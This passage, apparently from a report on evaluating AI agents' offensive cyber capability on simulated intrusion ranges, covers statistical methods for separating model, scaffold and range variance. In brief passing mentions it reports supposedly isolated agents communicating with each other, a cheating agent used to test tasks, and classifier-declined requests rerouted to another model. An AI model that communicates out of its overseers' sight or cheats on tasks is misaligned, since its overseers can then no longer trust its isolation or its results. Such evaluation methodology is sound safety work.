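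Bjarnason and colleagues tested only coding, so applying their results to intrusion is an inference. They expect longer tasks to amplify the variance, and intrusion runs are much longer than most coding tasks. An agent's actions also change the machines on a range, so it can't always undo a bad decision. But many ranges lead every successful agent through the same stages, which could reduce the differences between runs. A large budget also gives an agent time to recover from a poor start. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy differed in how long they took but not in whether they succeeded. Model variance in full-chain success is therefore likely to be largest for an agent near the limit of its ability, and the coding study can't provide a figure for it.

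### Irregular behavior in the scaffold

Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes of variation by the system layer where they enter. Five of their six layers correspond to the three kinds of variance in an intrusion trial. The sixth covers business consequences, such as a wrong refund, which are outcomes rather than causes.

| Layer | Examples | How to control it | Kind of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Temperature, pseudo-random draws | Match the model, input, settings and random draws | Model |
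| Model computation and serving | Batching, numerical precision | Seeds don't help; self-hosting gives some control | Model |
| Context construction | Stored memory, assembly of the prompt | Save the exact input and replay it | Scaffold |
| Parsing and orchestration | Retries, timeouts, fallback rules | Fix software versions and, where possible, timing | Scaffold |
| Tool and environment response | Files, databases, clocks | Use snapshots or recorded responses | Environment |

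The typology lists possible sources of variation but has no measurements to rank them. Context summaries may well have a large effect in long runs. The model writes each summary, so ordinary sampling affects the wording, but the scaffold controls when a summary is requested and what is discarded afterwards. If one run has used a few more tokens than another, its summary may come in the middle of a different piece of work. A detail left out of a summary may be permanently lost. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a password the agent needs later, the password would survive ten summaries only about 60% of the time. Both scaffolds in the coding study kept the full record, so its results include none of this variation.

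When a model works in parallel, small differences in timing can change a run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra can split a job among subagents, which are additional copies of the model. The model can also keep reasoning while a tool is still running. If a result arrives a few seconds later than in another run, the model may already have made the decision that the result would have changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, at higher effort settings Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes starts subagents to review its own work, and these can account for a large part of a session's cost. Under a fixed token budget, a run with many reviews would have fewer tokens left for working on the network.

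Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can ask of a model in a given period, can cause one run to affect another. Anthropic applies one combined limit to Claude Mythos 5.2, 5.1 and 5, so an evaluator who tests two of them at once may slow both down. Ten simultaneous runs of one model can also slow each other down. If the scaffold waits and tries again, the delay matters mainly when the run has a time limit. If it stops after three attempts, a busy hour could end several runs, and their failures would not be independent.

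A retry can even bring in another model. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that may decline a request, and developers can have Anthropic's system automatically send many declined requests to an older model, which doesn't receive Fable's earlier reasoning. In a cyber evaluation with this option on, some runs might be entirely Fable's work and others partly Claude Opus 5's. Evaluators should turn the option off, or at least record every switch between models.

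Some irregularities have more than one source. If a scaffold stops commands after ten minutes and a slow server in the range stretches a nine-minute command to eleven, the environment and the scaffold together cause the loss of the result. Evaluators can see this from a record of both the delay and the timeout, but not from the final outcome alone. Separating the contributions statistically requires runs that vary one source while holding the others fixed.

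Running the same model in a different scaffold makes a different agent, so the difference between the two agents' scores isn't scaffold variance. Devstral-2, for example, solved 63.5% of the coding tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Part of that gap may come from the scaffolds' limits, since nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls and R2E-Gym only 100. The other two models did better in R2E-Gym at their recommended temperatures, so neither scaffold is better for every model.

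Scaffold variance is the variation a scaffold introduces between runs when its code and settings stay the same. For example, a ten-minute timeout might interrupt a crucial command in three of ten runs. But if the evaluators raise the timeout to twenty minutes after the fifth run, they have tested two different agents five times each. The same applies when a provider updates a model halfway through a trial, which evaluators may not notice unless they record the exact version.

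### Temperature on current models

The description of an agent should include its temperature, along with its scaffold and token budget. Evaluators should keep the temperature constant within a set of runs and, if they want to know its effect, compare complete sets at different temperatures. Averaging DeepSWE-preview's two nano-agent results would give a success rate of 25.9%, which is wrong for both settings. The recommended temperature is the natural choice for estimating what ordinary users could do with a model. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do might try several temperatures, then test the best one in fresh runs so that a lucky result doesn't inflate the estimate.

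Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for many of the strongest models. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, but switching off a model's reasoning could change its abilities far more than a different temperature would. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature customers may set for that earlier model, a value that leaves the scores in the softmax formula unchanged.

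Google's interfaces are less uniform. Google Cloud's Japanese documentation page *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* has sample code that sets a temperature of 0 and a seed of 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort" and doesn't guarantee identical output. Schmalbach, writing about Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept temperature, top-p and top-k settings but ignore them. Ignoring a setting is riskier for an evaluator than returning an error, because the evaluator could label a trial "temperature 0" when the setting had no effect.

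Evaluators who run open-weight models on their own machines can still fully control temperature and, with suitable software, seeds. For the closed models, the main remaining control is reasoning effort, which determines how much the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic sets the default to high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who compares the two without specifying the effort would be comparing different levels of effort as well as different models.

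## How range behaviour changes outcomes, and how to measure it alone

An agent that always responded the same way to the same input could still succeed on one copy of a range and fail on another. A service may start a minute late in one copy, or a scheduled job may restart a server at an awkward moment. Simulated employees may open their email earlier in one copy than in another. The virtual machines share processors and memory, so a busy physical server slows them all down. An agent can also change the range by crashing a service it needs later.

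### From a fault to a failed run

Most differences between range instances have no effect on the result. A fault changes the result only if the agent runs into it, can't get around it and would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a file server starts late in 20% of range instances, half of the runs on those instances need it before it is ready, and the agent gives up in a quarter of those runs. The fault stops 2.5% of all runs (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25), which lowers a 60% success rate to 58.5%. If every run needed the server early and the agent always gave up, the rate would drop to 48%.

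The same fault can affect one agent a great deal and another hardly at all. A capable agent may wait, try again or find a different route if one exists. AISI arranged its earlier ranges as sequential attack chains. If such a chain has only one route, a permanent fault on that route stops every agent that reaches the fault.

### Infrastructure noise in coding evaluations

The best measurements of such effects come from coding. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a terminal. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed the agent's container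 as soon as it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

Anthropic reran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Three of the six show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
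| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the limit had no effect. Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole gain. With more memory, the agent could also use approaches that were impossible before.

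On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the model writes any of its solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves, which takes far less memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems and scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

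A memory limit that stays the same in every run is a fixed condition. The 6-point gap therefore shows how much two evaluators' results for the same agent could differ, but it doesn't measure the spread between one evaluator's runs. A brief memory spike that kills the container in one run but not in the next does create environment variance. Even under the strict limit, all infrastructure errors together affected only about 6% of runs. The figure could be higher for a range, which has more machines and longer runs.

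Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores don't measurably differ between them. The developers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Evaluators could calibrate a range in the same way, but comparing several limits using full agent runs would be expensive.

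### Replaying a fixed sequence of actions

A cheaper test replaces the agent with a script that carries out one known-good sequence of actions, from the starting position to the final objective. Evaluators run the script on many fresh range instances and count the failures. The script does the same thing every time, so if it works on one instance and fails on another, the range or the hardware under it must have behaved differently. An agent at temperature 0 is no substitute, because such agents still vary from run to run, as Bjarnason and colleagues found.

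Replays also use no tokens. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A script that repeated just the useful commands would cost only the machine time and would probably finish much sooner, so evaluators with the budget for only ten agent runs may be able to afford fifty replays.

Suppose the script reaches the final objective in 47 of 50 replays. The estimated failure rate is 3/50, or 6%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from about 1% to 17%. The lower end is the failure rate at which three or more failures in 50 replays would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. With 30 failures in 500 replays, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would shrink to between 4.1%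 and 8.5%.

The failure rate helps to show how many of an agent's failures the range could explain. Suppose that every fault that stops the script would also stop the agent, and that faults strike promising and hopeless runs equally often. If *f* is the script's failure rate and *q* is the agent's success rate on instances without such a fault, then

observed success rate = (1 − *f*) × *q*

For an agent with an observed success rate of 30% and *f* = 6%, *q* is about 32%. Even if *f* were 17%, *q* would be 36%, so most of this agent's failures must have come from the model, the scaffold or parts of the range that the script never used. If an agent would otherwise always succeed, the same faults would cause all of its failures.

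An agent that never fails also provides some evidence about the range. No fault stopped GPT-6.2 Astra in its 12 runs on Zero Energy. The exact 95% interval for the rate of faults it couldn't get around is therefore 0% to about 26%, too wide to be of much use.

Replays should take place under the same conditions as the agent runs, because a range that works on an idle server may fail when nine other instances share it. If the random seeds for the simulated employees vary in the agent runs, they should vary in the replays too. With a fixed seed, the employees try to do the same things in every replay, which makes failures easier to investigate, but the replays then test only one schedule.

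The closest published experiment appears in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), which introduces SOCBED, a simulated company network for research on detecting attacks. The researchers ran a scripted nine-step attack 40 times, ten for each combination of two laptops and two logging settings. Every run started from the same snapshots (saved states) of the virtual machines. The detection software caught four steps in every run with default logging and six in every run with more detailed logging.

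The number of alerts for two of the steps did change between replays, and the average number for two kinds of alert differed between the laptops. The researchers suspect that slight differences in performance caused the detection software to miss a varying share of the network traffic. The operating system's logs also varied noticeably, even though the script and the snapshots were the same. Small variations like these are therefore common, and they can leave a yes-or-no outcome unchanged.

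The experiment is only indirect evidence about intrusion trials, because the researchers counted alerts, not failed steps. Three of the nine steps never raised an alert, so the count might have missed a failure there. The script also waited 15 minutes after the machines started and three minutes between steps, which gave slow services time to catch up. Even if all 40 attacks worked completely, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate would still reach about 9%.

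### What a fixed script misses

A script can't adapt, so if a server takes 40 seconds to respond and the script waits only 30, the replay fails, while an agent would probably try again. Evaluators can measure this effect by running two versions of the script, one that keeps to a fixed timetable and one that repeats each action until it works or a generous time limit expires. If the first version succeeds in 47 of 50 replays and the second in 49 of 50, the difference suggests that most of the first version's failures came from timing problems that an agent that kept retrying would overcome. The remaining failure rate is 2%, with an exact interval from about 0.1% to 11%.

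But agents have their own time limits. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a guide to running a benchmark in which a model attacks a single Windows server, sets the default wait for a command's output at five minutes. The limit has to be long enough for slow commands to finish, but it also has to end the wait for commands that will never return. If the patient script waits longer than the scaffold would, it hides delays that would have affected the agent.

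A script also tests only its own path, so it cannot detect a faulty server that it never contacts, even though an agent might spend hours there. It also does not crash services by experimenting, as an agent may. A script usually finishes faster than an agent, which makes it more likely to miss a restart. If a server restarts once every 24 hours, a one-hour replay that starts at a random time has about a 4% chance of encountering the restart, compared with 64% for a 15.4-hour run. Evaluators can slow the script to the agent's pace or replay several routes.

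For these reasons, the script's failure rate can be higher or lower than the share of agent runs that the range ruins. It is most useful as an early warning. If a simple sequence of correct actions fails in a fifth of instances, evaluators should find out why before paying for agent runs.

Replays are harder to set up when a range has no planned solution. AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, so evaluators would have to use a recorded successful run. The two Astra models produced 23 such runs. Evaluators would remove the dead ends from a recording, save any tools the agent had built, and replace values that differ between instances, such as passwords. A recording that relied on the extra access from Zero Energy's setup error wouldn't work on a corrected range.

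A recorded success may also have been lucky, for example if the agent reached a server just before a scheduled job cut off access. If the same actions work in only 10 of 50 replays, evaluators know that this route depends heavily on how the range behaves. The agent might still have succeeded in the other 40 by noticing the problem and doing something else.

### Reference solutions and flaky tests

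Benchmark developers already run reference solutions, mainly to check that a task can be solved. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's developers test every new task with a strong model, an agent that attempts to cheat, and an "oracle agent" that carries out the reference solution. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* includes a command that runs the stored solutions to its capture-the-flag tasks. *Inspect Cyber*, the software that the UK's AISI uses to build its own ranges, also supports running reference solutions and lists verifying solvability among the best practices it promotes.

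A single successful run of the reference solution proves that a task is solvable, but it can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a fault occurs in 6% of instances, one run will miss it 94% of the time. Ten runs will all miss it about 54% of the time, and fifty about 5%.

Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed. Often the test doesn't wait long enough for a slow operation, or it depends on something an earlier test left behind. Engineers look for flaky tests by running the same tests repeatedly and in different orders. A replay applies the same method to a range by running an unchanged script repeatedly, each time on a fresh instance.

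Many environment problems can survive a coding benchmark's first review. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine depended on something online that had since changed, and eight others had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. The fixed tasks also included some with misleading instructions. Most of the agents compared scored higher after the fixes.

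A benchmark can lose a few tasks and still produce a usable score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Evaluators who use a single range have only one task, so they have to repair it if it breaks.

Whether earlier results remain valid after a repair depends on what was repaired. Terminal-Bench's developers now require new runs after any change to the agent's environment. If only the grading changes, they regrade the old runs, and if they fix a flaky reference solution, they keep the old results. By the same rule, evaluators who repair a range after five runs shouldn't combine those runs with later ones, but if they only fix their replay script, all the agent runs still count.

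### Runs that affect one another

The range can also create links between runs, for example when changes left by an earlier attempt affect a later one. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, observed this at RAND, a research organization. When they tested AI agents on hacking challenges, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. They draw a lesson for defenders, who may leave a system only partly repaired after an attack. For evaluators, it means that the second model's result was partly due to the first model's work.

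Leftovers from earlier runs can distort a count of successes even when evaluators test only one agent. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time on a clean instance and 50% of the time on one that an earlier run has used, ten runs on fresh instances would produce three successes on average, while ten consecutive runs on a single instance that nobody reset would produce 4.8. Leftovers can also lower the count, for example if the first run locks an account or fills up a disk.

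Meta recommends using each pair of attacking and target machines only once, so that every run starts from a known good state. Resetting the machines to a snapshot uses fewer resources, but it doesn't undo changes outside the snapshot. For example, an account that an agent has created on the internet will still exist in the next run.

Simultaneous runs can affect one another through shared hardware. If ten instances share a physical server and one agent starts a demanding job, the other nine may slow down together, and several runs might then fail in the same hour for the same reason. Running the trials one after another avoids this, but at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, ten runs would take almost 18 days. A compromise is to spread the instances over several servers and reserve a fixed share of memory and processing power for each.

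Agents may also make direct contact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that runs are independent just because they were designed to be. To check, they can give each instance its own passwords and its own final value for the agent to recover. If a password from instance 3 turns up in the record of run 7, information has passed between the two. Because these values differ, the replay script has to look them up on each instance, which makes it slightly harder to write.

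### Checks on order, host and starting state

Evaluators who compare two models should randomize the order of the runs. If they test one model on Monday and the other on Tuesday, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the days. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, although it didn't measure the effect. Evaluators can pair the runs, one from each model, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. A run can still affect the next one, but the same model won't always benefit.

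Plotting the outcomes in run order, and separately for each physical server, can then reveal patterns. Suppose four of ten runs succeed, all among the last five. If order made no difference, all four successes would fall in the last five runs only 2.4% of the time (5 of 210 possible arrangements), so evaluators should look for leftovers from earlier runs or a change in the range. The same calculation applies to two servers with five runs each. If one server has three of the four successes, the evidence is much weaker, because a split at least that favorable to that server would occur by chance 26% of the time. Ten runs can therefore reveal a severe problem but will often miss a moderate one.

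Checking the state of each instance before its run is more sensitive, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes. A program can test whether every service responds, whether the accounts match the specification and whether there are any unexpected files. SOCBED includes automatic tests that start all the machines and check their setup, logging and clocks, and whether the attacks work. Read-only checks can run on the instance the agent will use. A test attack would leave traces, so evaluators should run it on a separate instance or rebuild the range afterwards.

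## Dividing the spread between model, scaffold and range

Checks on order, hosts and starting states can expose a faulty range, but they don't show how much of the variation in outcomes the range causes. To measure that, evaluators have to run the same agent several times on each range instance, then compare the variation within instances with the variation between them.

### Splitting the variance of a yes-or-no outcome

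Let *p*ₑ be the agent's probability of success on instance *e*, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities, which is the overall success rate. Runs on instance *e* have a variance of *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ), while a run on a randomly chosen instance has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The law of total variance connects the two:

*p*(1 − *p*) = mean of *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ) + variance of *p*ₑ

The mean of *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ) equals *p* minus the mean of *p*ₑ², and the variance of *p*ₑ equals the mean of *p*ₑ² minus *p*². Adding the two cancels the mean of *p*ₑ² and leaves *p* − *p*².

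Suppose one service is very slow in half of all instances of a range. The agent never succeeds on those and succeeds 60% of the time on the others. Evaluators take ten instances, five of each kind, and run the agent five times on each, restoring the instance to the same starting state before every run. The overall success rate is 30%, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance within instances is 0.24 for the normal half and zero for the slow half, for an average of 0.12. Each instance's success rate is 0.3 away from the mean, so the variance between instances is 0.3² = 0.09.

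The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between instances, here 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. It is also the ordinary correlation between two runs on the same instance. The next run on an instance has a 60% chance of succeeding after a success, because the instance must be a normal one, and a 17% chance after a failure. The difference of 43 percentage points equals the intraclass correlation. The correlation would be 0 if all instances were equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the instance fully determined the outcome.

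### Why one run per instance can't reveal the split

Very different ranges can have the same overall success rate:

| Success rates on the instances | Variance within | Variance between | Intraclass correlation | Chance of 3 successes in 10 runs, one per instance | Chance that two runs on one instance differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every instance | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 42% |
| 60% on half, 0% on half | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 27% | 24% |
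| 100% on three in ten, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 27% | 0% |

If evaluators build a fresh instance for every run, the runs are independent and each has a 30% chance of success in all three cases. The number of successes then gives a valid estimate of the overall rate. But the probability of any given count is the same in all three cases, so the outcomes contain no information about the split, even with a thousand runs on a thousand instances. A second run on the same instance removes this limitation, because the chance that the two outcomes differ is twice the variance within instances.

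Researchers who train models face the same problem. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tried to separate how much scores varied between training runs from how much they varied between evaluations of one finished model. It could do so only because it evaluated one model twice, with results that differed by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points on most benchmarks. For models evaluated once, it could report only the error expected from the number of tasks.

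### Estimating the split from fifty runs

Suppose the five normal instances produce 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 successes in five runs each, and the slow instances produce none. That makes 15 successes in 50 runs. For an instance with *k* successes, the sample variance is *k*(5 − *k*)/20, and the average over the ten instances is 0.12.

The variance of the ten observed success rates is 0.127, but some of this is due to chance, because five runs give only a rough estimate of an instance's rate. That part equals the variance within instances divided by the number of runs on each, or 0.12/5 = 0.024. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.103 between instances, which gives an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.46, close to the true 0.43. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.51.

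The pattern is also hard to explain by luck. If the agent had a 30% chance of success on every instance, there would be only a 1.6% chance that five or more of the ten produced no successes. Evaluators could then run a fixed attack script on all ten. If it failed on exactly the five instances where the agent never succeeded, the range would be the likely cause, since five failures placed at random would match those instances only once in 252 times.

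The calculation should start from the results for each instance. Treating the experiment as five rounds of ten runs and measuring only how much the total varies between rounds wastes most of the information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs on each of 100 questions, with a coin flip deciding each answer. Both methods estimated the same quantity, but the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

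The variance within instances still mixes several sources, because restoring an instance fixes only its starting state. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that one model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 in three runs of the same task. The paper rules out the environment as the cause because the software was identical at the start of each run. An identical start excludes leftover data and setup differences but not, for example, a slow response halfway through. The model's sampling is probably the main cause, given how early the coding agents studied by Bjarnason and colleagues diverged, but the reset alone doesn't prove it.

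The split also depends on when evaluators save the snapshot. If they save it after the machines have started, a service that started badly stays bad in all five runs and adds to the variance between instances. If they save it before, the service starts afresh in each run. A fault that affects half of all starts would then give every instance a 30% success rate, and the intraclass correlation would fall from 0.43 to 0, even though the fault is as common and as damaging as before.

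With an open-weight model and repeatable software, evaluators can further divide the variance within instances by using several seeds on each instance and running each seed more than once. Two runs with the same seed and instance can start to diverge only because of the scaffold or the range. If such pairs have an average variance of 0.05, the remaining 0.07 of the 0.12 variance within instances comes from the choice of seed. A late response from a server may change everything the model writes afterwards, and this method correctly attributes those changes to the delay.

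### Crossed and blocked designs

Repeated runs on each instance form a nested design, because every run belongs to one instance. Other designs separate other sources:

| Design | What evaluators can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of one agent on each instance | Lasting differences between instances, and all other variation | Model, scaffold and changes in the range during a run |
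| Every model in every scaffold on every instance, with repeats | Differences between models, scaffolds and instances, and their interactions | The sources of variation between repeats |
| Every agent on every host or day | Differences between agents, and effects of the host or day | Instance and host, if each instance stays on one host |
| Several continuations from one point in a run | What happened before that point, and what happens after it | Model, scaffold and range after that point |

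An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the agent in the example fails on slow instances because its scaffold abandons any command after ten minutes. Evaluators try the same model in a second scaffold, which waits for an hour:

| | Normal service | Slow service | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute limit | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| One-hour limit | 60% | 60% | 60% |
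| Average | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The variance of the four success rates is 0.0675, and it divides into three equal parts of 0.0225 for the scaffold, the service and the interaction. The extra failures occur only when the slow service and the short limit coincide, so fixing either one removes them all. It would therefore be misleading to say that the range causes a third of the failures and the scaffold another third. With the longer limit, the intraclass correlation on the same instances is zero. An intraclass correlation therefore describes a particular agent on a particular range, and evaluators can't apply it to another agent.

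To detect an interaction, evaluators need several runs of each combination. With only one, they can't tell whether an agent failed because it copes badly with that instance or because it was unlucky. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, has a standard design for this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text. Every combination of prompt and model grades every response, and repeated runs are nested within each combination.

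A scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a customer-service test in which changing only the scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scaffold that provided worked examples was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it tripled the gap between the two models.

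In a blocked design, evaluators run every agent under each of several conditions they can't make identical, such as physical servers or days. If a busy server lowers two agents' success rates by 20 percentage points each, the difference between them stays the same. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends treating test days in military trials as a sample from all possible days, so that the results apply beyond the few days observed. Estimating how much days vary takes more than two or three of them, because two days give only one difference. Evaluators can copy the same snapshots to a second server to separate the effect of the server from that of the instances on it.

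### Branching from the middle of a run

In a branching design, evaluators restore the range and the agent's record of its work at a chosen point in a run, then let the agent continue from that point several times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this method to track an agent's chance of success as a run proceeds. Each continuation starts with the recorded messages, the unused part of the budget and a fresh seed. The researchers started with eight continuations at each selected point, and tracing a single run took 331 continuations on average. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, since four successes would leave a 95% interval for the success rate of about 22% to 78%.

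The law of total variance can also divide the variance in outcomes at a point within a run. If *V* is the chance of success at the branching point, the variance of *V* across runs measures how much of the variance arises before that point, and the mean of *V*(1 − *V*) measures how much arises after it. In the earlier example of an agent that picks at random between two parts of a network, branching just after the choice would show how much of the variance comes from it. Evaluators would need branches from many runs to estimate this, since branches from one run show only that run's chance of success.

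A sudden drop in *V* shows where a run went wrong but not always why. Suppose the chance of success falls from 60% to 5% when a command crashes a server. Evaluators can restore the state just before the command and rerun the same command many times. If the server always crashes, the agent made a bad choice. If it crashes only occasionally, the range's irregular behavior also contributed to the drop.

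Restoring the middle of a run is harder than restoring its beginning. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes two methods: loading a saved state, or resetting the environment and repeating all the recorded actions. Repeating the actions works only if the environment responds the same way each time, which evaluators of a range may doubt. A saved state has to include more than the conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also saves the state of the tools, the memory and the program that coordinates the agent. For a range, evaluators would have to save all the machines at the same moment, along with the scaffold.

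*Executable Prefix Values* drops any run that doesn't replay exactly, which ensures that every continuation starts from the true state. On a range, this rule would tend to exclude the runs in which the environment behaved irregularly, and so underestimate environment variance. Evaluators should report how many runs they dropped.

A trial can also restore the machines but not the agent's record. *Returning to Development States* (2026) does this with coding agents, giving a new agent the half-finished work but none of the earlier conversation. This measures how useful the machines' state is to a new agent. On a range, the new agent would lack any passwords the first agent had noted only in its record, so it could succeed much less often than an agent that resumed with the record.

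### Splits measured on sets of questions

The best published figures come from benchmarks, where the groups are questions or tasks instead of range instances. Wang calls the variance within questions prediction noise and the variance between them data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. The total variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate, so if temperature doesn't change *p*, it can change only the split. If every trial uses a fresh instance, a more consistent agent with the same average success rate therefore doesn't make the count of successes any less variable.

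Wang also recommends comparing models on the same questions. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

so the comparison becomes more precise when both models do well and badly on the same questions. In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the models' own randomness, which the researchers could reduce by averaging repeated answers.

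The same method works on a range. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time on normal instances and never on slow ones. If each makes ten runs on its own fresh instances, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If they use the same ten instances, each restored between the two runs, the covariance between their results is 0.09 and the standard error falls to about 15 points. Sharing instances wouldn't help if slow instances affected only one of the agents, because the covariance would then be zero.

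Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated intraclass correlations from 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. The correlations ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark.

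None of these figures is an estimate for a range. Benchmark designers deliberately choose questions of different difficulty, whereas instances of one range are supposed to be the same. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a value of 0.75 or more as good reliability, because the agent then gives consistent results on each question. Between instances of a range, the same value would mean that an agent's success depended mostly on which instance it got.

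Their estimates also show why the correction for chance matters. With GPT-4o on the hardest level, the correlation fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Their formula uses the variance of the observed averages without subtracting the part due to chance, which is large with only two attempts. Given the results for 64 attempts, this omission alone would produce an estimate of about 0.48 with two, so it can account for the whole decline. They also counted any query that took more than 120 seconds as wrong, so what they call the agent's inconsistency includes delays in the search service.

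Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, isolated one source by holding everything else fixed. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to carry out tasks involving images, and a language model judges whether it succeeded. They had the judge mark the same recorded runs three times, and separately repeated the full evaluation three times:

| Model tested | Standard deviation, judge only | Standard deviation, full evaluation |
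|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

A full evaluation includes the judge, so its true variance should be at least as large as the judge's alone. For KIMI 2.6 it appears smaller, and subtracting the judge's variance from the total would give a negative variance for everything else. This is probably because three repetitions are too few. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The full repetitions also varied the agent, the simulated user and the environment together, so even precise estimates wouldn't show how much each contributed.

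### Mixed-effects logistic models

When the design includes several models, scaffolds and instances, evaluators can estimate all the effects together. The usual tool for yes-or-no outcomes is a mixed-effects logistic model, which adds up effects on the scale of log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For model *i*, scaffold *j* and instance *k*,

logit P(success) = β + *m*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ + *e*ₖ + (*ms*)ᵢⱼ + (*me*)ᵢₖ + (*se*)ⱼₖ

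where β is a baseline and the terms in brackets are interactions. A scaffold that fails only when a service is slow would appear in (*se*)ⱼₖ. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed and others random. A fixed effect is a separate number for each model or scaffold the evaluators want to compare. A random effect is a draw from a population, which suits instances, because no one cares about instance 7 for its own sake.

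This formula has no separate term for model variance, the randomness in a single model's output. The term *m*ᵢ describes how one model differs from another. Model variance enters at the last step, in which a run with, say, a 30% chance of success either succeeds or fails. Scaffold variance and changes in the range during a run also enter at that step and have no separate terms.

The standard version assumes that the random effects are normally distributed and independent of one another, and that runs are independent once the effects are known. The slow-service example breaks the normality assumption, because its instances fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average, and a success rate of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity. A fitted model would give the slow instances a low but positive chance of success.

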